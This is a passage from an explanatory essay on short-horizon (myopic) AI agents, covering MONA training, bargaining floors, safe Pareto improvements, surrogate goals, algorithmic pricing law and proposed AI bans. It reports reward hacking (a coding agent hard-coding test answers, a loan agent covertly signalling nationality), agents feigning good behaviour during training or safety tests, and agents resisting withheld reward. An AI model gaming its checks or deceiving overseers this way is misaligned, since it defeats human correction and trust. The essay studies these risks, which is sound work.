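An unfamiliar strategy that scores 15 may also be a reward hack. Suppose a fraction *p* of such strategies are really worth −20, perhaps because the agent has misled a regulator. Their average value is 15 − 35*p*, which is below the familiar strategy's 10 when *p* exceeds 1/7. In that case, a deployer who bears the whole loss should prefer MONA. A deployer who bears none of the loss, or who looks only at the scores, will prefer ordinary training whatever *p* is.

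This matters for competition because a MONA agent will usually score worse on the training measure, which ordinary training maximises directly. In the coding experiment, a deployer who trusted the training score would have dropped the MONA agent, while one with good independent tests would have kept it. In the loan experiment, even independent tests of accuracy would have favoured the ordinarily trained agent, because using nationality really did improve the predictions. A lender would have kept the MONA agent only if the lender, or someone it answered to, cared how the agent reached its decisions.

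Evan Hubinger, who has argued for myopia as a safety property, also concedes that developers already know how to build myopic optimisers if they don't care about competitiveness. MONA is an attempt to recover some of that competitiveness, but good approval feedback is expensive. Lindner told Filan that this expense probably outweighs any savings on computing from the simpler training, though rewarding good early steps can also help an agent learn from fewer attempts.

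In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems, whose developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. They recommended studying it in preparation for much more capable systems. In the discussion of their accompanying post, one of MONA's designers said the core team had moved on, and invited others to compare MONA with ordinary training on realistic tasks.

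### Bargaining with somebody else's foresight

A MONA agent can follow a long-term strategy that it would never have found by pursuing immediate rewards. For example, the chain store loses 1 by fighting a new competitor and gets 0 by giving way. If the overseer expects one fight to keep out three later competitors, and keeping each one out is worth 2 to the store, the overseer adds 6 to the score for fighting. Fighting then scores 5 and giving way scores 0, so the agent fights. In general, it fights whenever the overseer's approval for fighting exceeds the approval for giving way by more than 1.

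This resembles the earlier remedy of deducting points when an agent yields, but here the overseer can adjust the amount to the situation. The overseer could approve of fighting an early challenger, when many others are watching, and of yielding to the last one. After training, the agent can follow this policy without consulting the overseer about each challenger.

MONA therefore puts deployers at little disadvantage when they already understand the strategy they need, as negotiators understand walk-away points and governments understand reputation. The disadvantage is greater for strategies that experts haven't discovered. For example, people had studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma for decades before Press and Dyson described extortion in 2012. Until then, an overseer would have had little reason to approve the unusual mixture of moves that extortion requires. An overseer who knew about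 extortion could have approved those moves or trained an agent to resist them.

A deployer's disadvantage may therefore shrink as rivals reveal their methods. But an overseer who approves a method knowing only that it is profitable, and not why, can reintroduce reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that forecasts the loan agent's success. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the agent's summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing the nationality was there. An overseer who approved pricing decisions because a market forecast high profits could encourage illegal collusion in the same way.

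In another test, approval depended on what happened when a frozen copy of a model completed the task. The loan agent again learned to signal nationality covertly through its tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal. Short-horizon training didn't prevent this, since the approval itself depended on the outcome.

Deployers can also choose how much an agent does in each step. Lindner gave Filan the example of a research agent that works for an hour before an overseer judges its approach, instead of working for a day and getting a score for the result. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. A longer step lets the agent discover more strategies, but also gives it more opportunity to deceive the overseer before anybody checks its work.

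But a longer horizon doesn't always earn more. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision in which an agent that considers one step earns 91, while one that considers two earns −91, because the path that looks better after two steps is worse in the end. In the grid experiment, longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but they also helped it complete the task when approval was noisy.

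### Agents that look further ahead than their training

Even perfectly myopic training may produce an agent that plans for the distant future. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day. Training might give it the goal of collecting stamps indefinitely, because that goal is simpler than one that expires at midnight. Both goals can produce the same behaviour during training.

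Approval based on predicted outcomes could also lead an agent to plan for the long term, a possibility the essay takes from Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training*. Suppose a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An agent could score well by learning to predict user growth and choosing features that increase it, so it would be planning for long-term growth even though its training rewards one feature at a time. Lindner accepts that such an agent could do well under MONA, but argues that training is unlikely to produce one that schemes over many steps, because the early steps of a scheme usually look odd to an overseer.

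Hubinger has described how deception might lengthen an agent's horizon. In the essay's version, a stamp-collecting agent cares only about blue stamps and loses reward by passing up the others. If training made it care about the distant future, it might collect every colour during training, to avoid further changes to its goal, and pursue blue stamps after deployment. It would then earn more reward, so training could favour the longer horizon. Correcting the agent's goal would also raise the reward, and it is unclear which change would be easier.

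Farquhar and colleagues mention the risk that an agent might reason about its own situation and use a single step to bind its future selves to a plan. MONA doesn't reward this, but it doesn't rule it out. A commenter on their post compares the agent's successive steps to generations in an economic model, each of which cares only about itself and may want to limit what the next can do. Short-sighted agents could therefore make commitments, although they would have no reason to value the later benefits for their own sake.

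Researchers can't determine an agent's horizon just by observing that it pursues reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that scored the model and preferred one style of code, while the model's users or developer preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed how strongly the model followed the grader's preferences.

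This difference tended to grow over a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, a late version's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. But the method doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake, which could have a short horizon, from one that wants approval to avoid modification or gain influence later, which would need a longer horizon.

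A truly short horizon doesn't make an agent's goals safe. The coding agent sometimes cheated in one step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalising long programs. They defend MONA by arguing that people can detect and correct such failures more easily than a plan spread over many steps. That argument becomes less convincing as agents do more in each step.

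### Deployers as an outer loop

Choosing among agents after training could undo a short horizon produced by training. Copying the most successful agents had this effect in the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Krueger and colleagues. A small example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen even when nobody rewards foresight.

Five agents cooperate with their past selves and earn 0 each round. One switches to defecting. After every round, a copy of the highest scorer replaces the lowest:

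| Round | First defector | Its copy | Each cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | | 0 |
| **2** | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains an agent points only in the round after it last cooperated, and then loses it half a point a round. The copy gets the same brief gain because it replaces an agent that had been cooperating. From round 3, both defectors score below the cooperators, and if the process continues, copies of cooperators have replaced both by round 6. Selection depends only on the latest scores, but those scores depend partly on earlier choices.

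Deployers who keep the agents with the best quarterly results apply a similar rule. An agent that gave up profit in January to gain a loyal customer in March would look better at the end of the quarter than one that didn't, even if its developers had rewarded each sale separately.

This selection could be much weaker in markets than in the experiment. Krueger and colleagues found that far-sighted behaviour emerged when populations were large and selection was frequent, but companies often choose among a handful of leading models and may keep one for months. *Non-myopia stories* treats engineers' adjustments to training as a weak outer loop of this kind, and leaves open whether they select strongly enough to lengthen an agent's horizon. Picking one model out of eight supplies only three bits of information, and it can't favour foresight if all eight have equally short horizons.

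Competition might lengthen agents' horizons first through prompts and settings, because there are many more of these than models and deployers can copy them easily. Selection could also affect the models themselves if developers trained new ones on records from the most profitable accounts.

A simulation of news recommendation suggests what deployers might get from copying their most accurate systems. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders to predict which articles users would click, and every ten steps replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster than without copying, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. The recommenders could improve their scores by making their audience easier to predict. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system might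 pass a test for this behaviour that a stronger one would fail.

The same paper weakens one piece of evidence that short horizons can fail without an outer loop. The simple learner that sometimes cooperated did so in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers gave it a particular first memory and starting state. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to counter the outer loop. The agents rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of one agent's patience goes to the next agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowered cooperation to near the level seen without selection in most settings, though it could still reach 20% with ten agents and selection after every round. A company could rotate its sales agents among customers before comparing their results, but it would stop rewarding them for building good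 customer relationships, which may be worth a lot to the company. Rotation also failed to reduce the changes in the news experiment, where the audiences became so different that a recommender suited to one no longer suited the next.

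## Commitments made for an agent that cannot make its own

If an agent keeps giving way, its deployer can restrict which deals it may accept without changing its goal or horizon. Suppose two sides must agree on how to divide 100, or both get nothing. An agent that accepts anything positive gets 1 from a rival committed to demanding 99. But if the deployer has barred the agent from accepting less than 40, and the rival sees this before committing itself, the rival does best to demand 60, leaving the agent with 40.

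The agent doesn't need to understand this floor or look further ahead. A few lines of ordinary software can reject every offer below 40 and pass the others on. But the floor has to cover the whole deal. If it applied only to the price, an agent could close a deal by agreeing to a price of 40 and adding free delivery that costs its deployer 39.

Some language models need a floor, meaning a minimum profit set for them, even when nobody is threatening them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations in which two language models, a buyer and a seller, bargained over a quantity and a payment. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu conclude that weaker models need an automatic profit check, which amounts to a floor of zero.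 They also cite a study by Chen and Huang in which language-model suppliers bargaining with people needed an externally set minimum profit to behave stably.

A deployer can also change an agent's share by changing how patient its prompt tells it to be. The agents knew each other's stated patience, and these patience levels explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental settings produced. But making an agent more patient lengthens its horizon, at least within one negotiation, while a floor lets the deployer hold out for more without lengthening the agent's horizon.

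### When the other side's limits are unknown

A floor prevents a deal when meeting it would leave the rival with less than its alternative is worth. Suppose that alternative is equally likely to be worth any amount between 20 and 80, and the deployer doesn't know the amount. The table shows what different floors earn on average against two kinds of rival. A committed rival takes as much as the floor allows. A fair-minded rival offers half the gains from the deal and raises its offer to meet the floor if that still leaves it with at least what its alternative is worth.

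| Floor | Chance of a deal | Average from a committed rival | Average from a fair-minded rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 1 | 25 |
| **20** | 100% | 20 | 26.7 |
| **40** | 67% | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| **60** | 33% | 20 | 20 |

The best floor against a committed rival is 40, although it loses a third of the deals. A deployer who judged agents by how many deals they closed would probably remove it. A floor of 60 is much better than no floor against committed rivals but worse than no floor against fair-minded ones, so it is worth setting only if more than about a fifth of rivals are committed.

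### Making the floor hold

If the rival doesn't know about the floor, it demands 99, the agent refuses, and the deployer gets 0 instead of 1. The deployer therefore has to publish the floor. This has a drawback, because a rival that would have offered 50 now knows that 40 is enough.

The deployer must also be unable to remove the floor during the negotiation. Once the rival has committed to demanding 99, the deployer would rather take 1 than nothing, and a rival that expects this will ignore the floor. A contract can prevent this by making the deployer pay a third party 40 for accepting any offer below the floor, which is more than any such offer is worth. The third party must also refuse to waive the payment, or the deployer could offer it part of the 1 in exchange for a waiver.

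Rivals may not need to inspect the agent's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments whose breach others can detect afterwards from the players' actions. A floor can work this way if a marketplace publishes completed deals, because a single sale below 40 would show that it was false. But a record of past sales can't show that the deployer will keep to the floor next time.

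Timing also matters, because a floor of 40 gets nothing against a rival already committed to demanding 99. Deployers can avoid this by setting the floor before they know whom the agent will meet, but their rivals can do the same. In an example from the 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either finds out.

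Deployers choosing floors are therefore playing Chicken themselves. If two floors leave something over, let the sides split the remainder equally:

| | Other's floor is 40 | Other's floor is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Floor of 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Floor of 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If neither deployer can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each sets a floor of 60 with probability 1/5. Both then get nothing 4% of the time, and each averages 48. That is far better than getting 1 from a committed rival, but a clash between states could do much more harm than a lost deal.

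### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol is meant to prevent such clashes by giving parties time to withdraw their commitments. Parties publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or a system run by an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, such as one minute. Before then, the party that made it submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals the decision afterwards. The party that published later can make its decision depend on the earlier party's.

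Suppose two deployers publish floors of 60 one second apart, too close for the later deployer to have seen the earlier floor. With ordinary commitments, both would get nothing. Under the protocol, the later deployer submits "withdraw if the earlier floor stands". The earlier deployer keeps its floor and gets 60, and the later one gets 40.

The decisions are secret because letting parties prove early that they would never withdraw would start a new race to do so. Anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline can therefore cancel the commitment. Another rule lets the earlier party make its decision depend on a new offer from the later one. For example, suppose a driver who swerves in Chicken loses 20 and the winner gains 10. The later driver can offer to stop, publicly declare the other the winner and pay them 1, if the other stops too. The later driver then loses 1 instead of 20,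 and the winner gains 11.

The protocol requires little of a myopic agent. If the earlier commitment stands, withdrawing is the later party's best response, so a myopic agent in that position will withdraw without being told to. The deployer, or software acting for it, has to publish commitments early, notice when they clash, and stop making binding commitments anywhere else.

This last condition is the main weakness, because a deployer who wants to bully others can sign an irrevocable contract outside the system. The proposed remedy is for participants to penalise outside commitments, and to adopt the protocol before anyone knows who will be fastest or strongest. But whoever penalises others also loses something by doing so, and each participant would rather leave it to someone else. A far-sighted deployer may also refuse to withdraw, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Even when everybody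 complies, the faster publisher still gets 60 and the other gets 40.

### Replacing the worst outcome with a harmless one

A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents bargain so that every party does at least as well as it would have without the change, however the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, backed by an army, who can demand the desert or refrain. If both demand it, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1.

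The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat two clashing demands as though they were worth −3. The representatives now face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should choose the same way. But two clashing demands without armies are really worth 1 to each country. In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, so war would have broken out one time in sixteen. Avoiding war raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can tell that this is an improvement without estimating how likely war was.

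The representatives must avoid actions that are always worse than another, and must play strategically identical games in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the representatives can't make further commitments or delegate the decision again. An agent that cannot precommit therefore suits the scheme better than a more sophisticated one. The deployers have the harder job, because their instructions must be public, binding and conditional on the other side giving matching instructions. If the instructions weren't conditional, one country could disarm while the other sent its army.

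Sometimes one deployer can act alone by giving its agent a *surrogate goal*. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a business owner, Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking him unless he leaves the market. Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success, but Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat. This works only if Alice believes that his agent treats the two threats alike.

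Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of building a surrogate goal into language models, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive harmless one. The simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. Two others worked much better: fine-tuning a model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, and using three separate prompts. With the first prompt, the model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, and with the second, it rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one. It then responds to the rewritten message under a third prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects, whereas the others sometimes changed behaviour in unrelated situations.

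Neither version gets a larger share for an agent that accepts 1 out of 100, because once a deal divides the full 100, one side can gain only if the other loses. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an advantage that these schemes leave each side's demands unchanged, since higher demands could make conflict more likely and lower ones could make a side easier to exploit. A deployer would still need a floor to get a larger share, and could use a safe Pareto improvement to make clashes between floors less damaging.

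### Safer conflict can raise demands

If a clash does less harm, each side may demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops *renegotiation*, which illustrates this problem. Each side commits to its original demand, but also to accepting a better outcome if the demands clash. One version leaves each side at least as well off as if it had given in completely. If both sides demand at least 60 out of 100, each would then get 40 instead of nothing.

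The scheme would raise the deployers' average from 48 to 49.6 if they kept choosing a floor of 60 a fifth of the time. But under the scheme, a deployer who sets a floor of 60 gets 60 against a floor of 40 and 40 against a floor of 60, so never does worse than with a floor of 40. If both deployers switch to 60, each gets 40, less than the 48 they averaged before the scheme.

The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that a side should join only if joining doesn't encourage the other to demand more. It considers two tests. A side passes the first if it makes the same demand whether or not the other joins. The deployers who moved to 60 pass, since they demand 60 either way. A side passes the second, stricter test only if it would have made the same demand had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. The deployers fail this one because they raised their floors expecting a soft landing.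 The Center hasn't settled whether the stricter test is necessary, and it could be hard to verify whether a side passes either test, because both concern what somebody would have done in different circumstances.

Surrogate goals may avoid the problem if the deployer adopts them before setting any demands. An agent that already dislikes burned money as much as hostile adverts has the same reason to be cautious as before. But this conflicts with using a floor, because a deployer who personally sets the floor knows that the surrogate threat is harmless.

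*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) offers a way to keep the deployers cautious too. It uses a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers agree to write their moves on paper instead of driving. Whatever they write, they carry out a safe outcome worth 6 in total, then make payments that leave each driver with what the written moves would have given them.

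If both write "dare", each must still end up with −9, which leaves 24 points over. They promise these points to an outsider, who pays for the promise in advance. An outsider who expects each driver to dare one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. The drivers split this payment, which raises their average from 2.67 to 3. They still lose as much as before when both dare, so the payment gives them no reason to dare more often. But they must not commit to reckless play before the sale, since that would raise the price, and the buyer must have no way to influence their moves.

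The sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a deployer can accept any proposal from the other side that leaves no further safe improvement possible, and will usually still gain from avoiding conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in random two-player games, allowing payments made improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one, since the players then had money to divide.

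### Whether the combined system is still safe

Software that rejects any offer below a fixed floor gives a myopic agent no new reason to deceive its developers. The agent still has no incentive to behave well now for a later payoff, and the software has no goals. The surrogate-goal experiments also suggest that a commitment is less likely to affect other behaviour if it stays in the software surrounding the agent.

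The system can still acquire a long horizon from whoever or whatever sets the floor. A person who chooses a floor of 40 and reviews it once a year adds only their own foresight. But a second program that adjusts the floor to maximise profit over the year may learn to refuse good deals in January so that rivals offer more in June. If its owner reviews its results each quarter, it may also learn to make those results look good until the review has passed. The negotiating agent would still be myopic, but the second program would have the incentives that a short horizon was supposed to remove.

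Even a floor that a person sets can be dangerous if nobody can change it. Suppose rivals' alternatives improve until they are worth between 60 and 100. An agent with a floor of 40 will then make almost no deals until the commitment ends. Myopic agents are appealing partly because people can see and correct their mistakes, and an irrevocable commitment prevents the correction.

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about the opposite mistake, that developers will forbid too much. A rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval could stop it from adopting a surrogate goal after a war had left nobody to approve the change. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and expects this to add very little risk. But the system would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, at a time when no one could overrule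 it. Deployers can avoid the need for the exception by installing the surrogate goal in advance.

In commerce, a commitment can often be short. A floor has to hold only until the rival decides, so a deployer can lock it for one negotiation and review it before the next. This works less well against a rival that can wait for the review. A threat of automatic retaliation has to stay in force for as long as an attack is possible, which could be decades. During that time, a false alarm could trigger it even if every agent involved were perfectly myopic and none had deceived anyone.

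## Laws and market rules that change the payoff to commitment

A deployer who sets a floor restrains only its own agent, but a legislature or a marketplace can restrain the rival too. It can outlaw the rival's commitment or slow its reactions, and could even ban agents that plan far ahead. Deployers could then keep a short-horizon agent without falling behind.

### Requiring sellers to respond to the market

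The main question in competition law is whether sellers agreed on a price. Hartline explains that the law allows sellers to reach high prices without an explicit agreement, which it calls tacit collusion. Software can do this without anyone intending it. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, a common trial-and-error method called Q-learning learned to keep prices high through tit-for-tat, though its source code contained no plan to collude. Simpler versions that don't store past prices can also end up charging too much, because they wrongly treat the market they are learning about as unchanging.

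Hartline and colleagues propose a test that counts a seller as competitive if its swap regret shrinks towards zero, meaning that it couldn't have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. The test does not depend on intent or agreement. Any seller can pass by using a standard learning algorithm, whatever its competitors do. Sellers may use private information about demand, and they can keep their code secret because the regulator needs only market data.

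A seller that commits to a high price fails this test. Hartline describes a market in which one seller does so, its competitors best respond with fairly high prices, and all of them earn more. Hartline leaves open whether this is collusion, and points out that nobody could distinguish this seller from an ignorant one that charges too much. The ignorant seller also fails the test, and competitors that best respond to either seller pass.

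In Brown and MacKay's coercion example, the algorithmic firm charges 1.93 and the myopic seller charges 2.15. The algorithmic firm fails the regret test because it would have earned 0.23 more per period by cutting its price. The myopic seller's result depends on how the regulator estimates what other prices would have earned. If the regulator assumes that the algorithm would have stayed at 1.93, the seller's regret is 0.53, which makes the victim look less competitive than the firm coercing it. If the regulator instead uses the seller's own experiments with other prices, the seller passes, because the algorithm immediately punished every lower price the seller tried, and no price in the records earned more than 2.15 did.

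A short-horizon agent that best responds would therefore comply with such a law automatically, while its rival would have to give up the threat. The law would also restrict patient sellers. A seller that keeps its price high today so that a competitor will do the same tomorrow has regret in every round. A seller that always sells printers at a loss to profit from ink later does too, unless the regulator counts the two products together. A brief introductory offer would be allowed, because its cost becomes negligible when averaged over many rounds.

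The test needs a lot of data. With *k* possible prices, a highest price of *p*, and a seller that tries every price in at least a fraction α of rounds, the number of rounds required grows roughly with

(*kp*/α*r*)²,

where *r* is the regret the regulator will tolerate. A seller that tries each price in 1% of rounds takes 25 times as long to test as one that tries each in 5%. Sellers with regret between *r* and 2*r* may pass or fail. A committed seller that never varies its price would be especially hard to assess, although Hartline and colleagues have since relaxed the requirement that sellers try every price.

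Unknown costs are a bigger problem. If the regulator doesn't know what a product costs to make, the test uses whichever cost makes the seller look most competitive. Production is free in the coercion example, but the algorithmic firm's price of 1.93 would be its best response to its rival's price of 2.15 if each unit cost it about 1.09. A regulator who saw only these prices would infer that cost and pass the firm. Hartline reports the same kind of error in a simulation of Q-learning. A regulator with earlier records could catch the error here, because the firm's apparent cost would jump from 0 to 1.09 when it installed the algorithm.

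### Laws about shared software

Recent American rules deal mainly with coordination. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It wouldn't apply to the firm in Brown and MacKay's model, which uses its own software and influences its competitor without recommending a price, by making every price except the one it wants the competitor to charge less profitable.

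A New York law in force since December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among several owners. The US Justice Department also sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, over its use of data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data used to train it would have to be at least a year old.

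A single firm that writes its own pricing rule and reads its competitors' public prices falls outside all three. The Federal Trade Commission's claim about Amazon's Project Nessie comes closer to covering such a firm, because it relies on a general ban on "unfair methods of competition" that doesn't require an agreement. If the claim succeeds, American law might apply to some commitments by a single firm. For now, a deployer whose myopic agent faces a committed pricing algorithm can't rely on competition law to remove the threat.

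### Slowing everyone down, or only one seller

Market rules can weaken a threat without determining whether it is legal. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim studied the reward for speed using two investments that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices briefly diverge, the first trader to notice can make a nearly certain profit. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical divergence went from lasting 97 milliseconds to 7, so traders had to be faster to win, but the profit from each one barely changed.

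"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" proposes frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then trades them all at one price. Suppose the interval is 100 milliseconds and one trader is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another. The faster trader benefits only from news that arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds, or one-thousandth of the interval. When news arrives earlier, both traders' orders reach the same auction and the better price wins.

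An online marketplace could do something similar by having all sellers submit new prices at the same moment each day. In Brown and MacKay's example, a rival could then commit to a price but could not react to the myopic seller's price, and the myopic seller would earn 0.82 while the rival earned 0.76. The rival might still threaten to retaliate the next day if the seller cuts its price. This threat could influence a far-sighted seller, but a myopic one would ignore it, so a short horizon protects the seller under this rule.

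Slowing down only one seller, however, can lead to higher prices. In 2016, under a settlement with Australia's competition regulator, the petrol retailer Coles Express gave up a service that showed the large chains each other's prices in near real time, while its competitors kept their access. Byrne and colleagues found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025) that price competition then softened, so drivers paid more.

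In Brown and MacKay's example, if one firm can react instantly but can't commit for longer, both firms charge more and earn more than when neither can react. A seller can therefore benefit from losing its fast view of the market, because its competitors know that it can't respond quickly if they undercut it. To help both customers and slower sellers, a regulator would need to limit every seller's speed.

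### Banning agents that plan too far ahead

Price rules leave deployers free to use far-sighted agents elsewhere. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes a more direct restriction. It defines a long-term planning agent as one designed to prefer the plan it expects to serve its goal best over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind, trained to maximise reward, would have an incentive to stop people from withholding the reward. It might also recognise safety tests and behave well until they were over. Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing can't show such agents to be safe, and that governments should forbid developers from building any that would be capable enough to be dangerous.

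A ban on AI planning would help short-horizon agents more than any pricing law, because it would remove the far-sighted systems that might replace them. It wouldn't remove committed rivals such as extortioners and coercive pricing algorithms, because these don't plan ahead. Their human owners may have planned ahead, but the ban wouldn't cover human planning.

The US bill closest to such a ban, introduced by Sanders and Casar in September 2026, doesn't single out AI with a long horizon. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Such a plan would presumably take many steps, but the definition depends on what a system could do, whether or not it gives weight to distant consequences.

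The bill would also outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, says the first of the six listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Neither depends on an agent's horizon. A research agent that works for an hour and then waits for approval, as Lindner recommends, could be illegal because it automates AI research, while a far-sighted pricing agent with neither characteristic might remain legal.

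Reason argues that the bill would criminalise systems already in use, since its sponsors say today's models can automate research. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six traits. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Developers unsure which systems are banned would have reason to build less capable ones, but shortening the horizon of a capable system wouldn't make it legal.

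A new federal agency might eventually do more for short-horizon agents. The bill would pause advanced AI development until the agency had written safety rules, and developers would then need its approval before deployment. The agency could make approval easier for agents trained one step at a time. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That bill would also restrict a capability regardless of an agent's horizon.

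### How an inspector would check the horizon

Training records are the obvious place to start, because they show the discount factor, the length of each episode, and whether later results affected the scores for earlier actions. The law would have to limit the length of a step, because a developer could otherwise set the discount factor to zero and define a step as a year's work. Even accurate records can mislead, since myopic training may produce an agent that plans further ahead, and an overseer can score actions using forecasts of later outcomes.

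An inspector could also test behaviour, for example with the button that adds 1 to the agent's reward now and subtracts 10 in the next episode. An agent that refuses to press it is probably looking ahead. An agent that presses it may be myopic, or it may have recognised the test and accepted a net loss of 9 to get deployed. The test is therefore least reliable for capable, deceptive agents, which are the most important ones to catch. Cohen and colleagues would avoid this problem by regulating the resources needed to build such agents, including computing power, instead of relying on tests of finished systems.

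Controls on computing power do not cover ways to lengthen an agent's horizon that don't require a large training run. A company can tell an agent in its prompt to maximise profit over the year, or attach a second program that adjusts the agent's limits every month. An inspector would need to examine the whole system as the company uses it, and check again when the company changes a prompt.

In markets, swap regret could provide indirect evidence of how far ahead an agent plans. A seller that keeps giving up profit in the current round may be planning ahead, following a commitment or making a mistake. A swap-regret test can't distinguish between these explanations, and passing it wouldn't prove that the agent is myopic. The difference between the explanations may not matter to a pricing regulator, because customers pay the same high price in each case, but it matters a great deal to a safety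 regulator.

### When companies wait for each other

Even without a ban, developers may hold back a risky agent if releasing it early would cost them more than they'd gain. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. If a firm releases an unsafe product, it pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. If both products are safe, the firm that released first keeps more than half the market. The model doesn't include agents' horizons, but a developer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to release a far-sighted agent before testing it thoroughly.

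Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1 per period for a firm with the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm 5. Releasing early then loses an average of 0.2 in the first period. Waiting reveals for certain whether the product is safe, but a firm that releases alone and early keeps 80% of the market if both products are safe. If both periods count equally, the firms' average profits are:

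| | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wait** | 0.48 each | 0.40 each |
| **Only one releases early** | 0.47 for that firm, 0.29 for the other | 0.44 for that firm, 0.16 for the other |
| **Both release early** | 0.38 each | 0.30 each |

If the risks are unrelated, each firm does better by waiting if the other waits (0.48 against 0.47) and by releasing early if the other does (0.38 against 0.29). They may therefore both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the rush a race driven by "fear of missing out". If the risks are identical, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.30 instead of the 0.40 they would get if both waited.

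Similar products make a race more likely. A firm whose product is safe can expect its competitor's to be safe too, so it has more to gain from winning customers first. Many AI products are built on the same few models, so their risks may be closely related.

When the firms' risks are unrelated, a rule that reassures each firm that the other will wait may be enough, since neither gains by breaking it. The rule needs a penalty when the risks are identical, because each firm then gains by going first. Raising a firm's liability for an unsafe product from 5 to just above 5.2 removes that gain, but each firm could still rush for fear that the other will. If liability is above 6.4, waiting is best whatever the other firm does.

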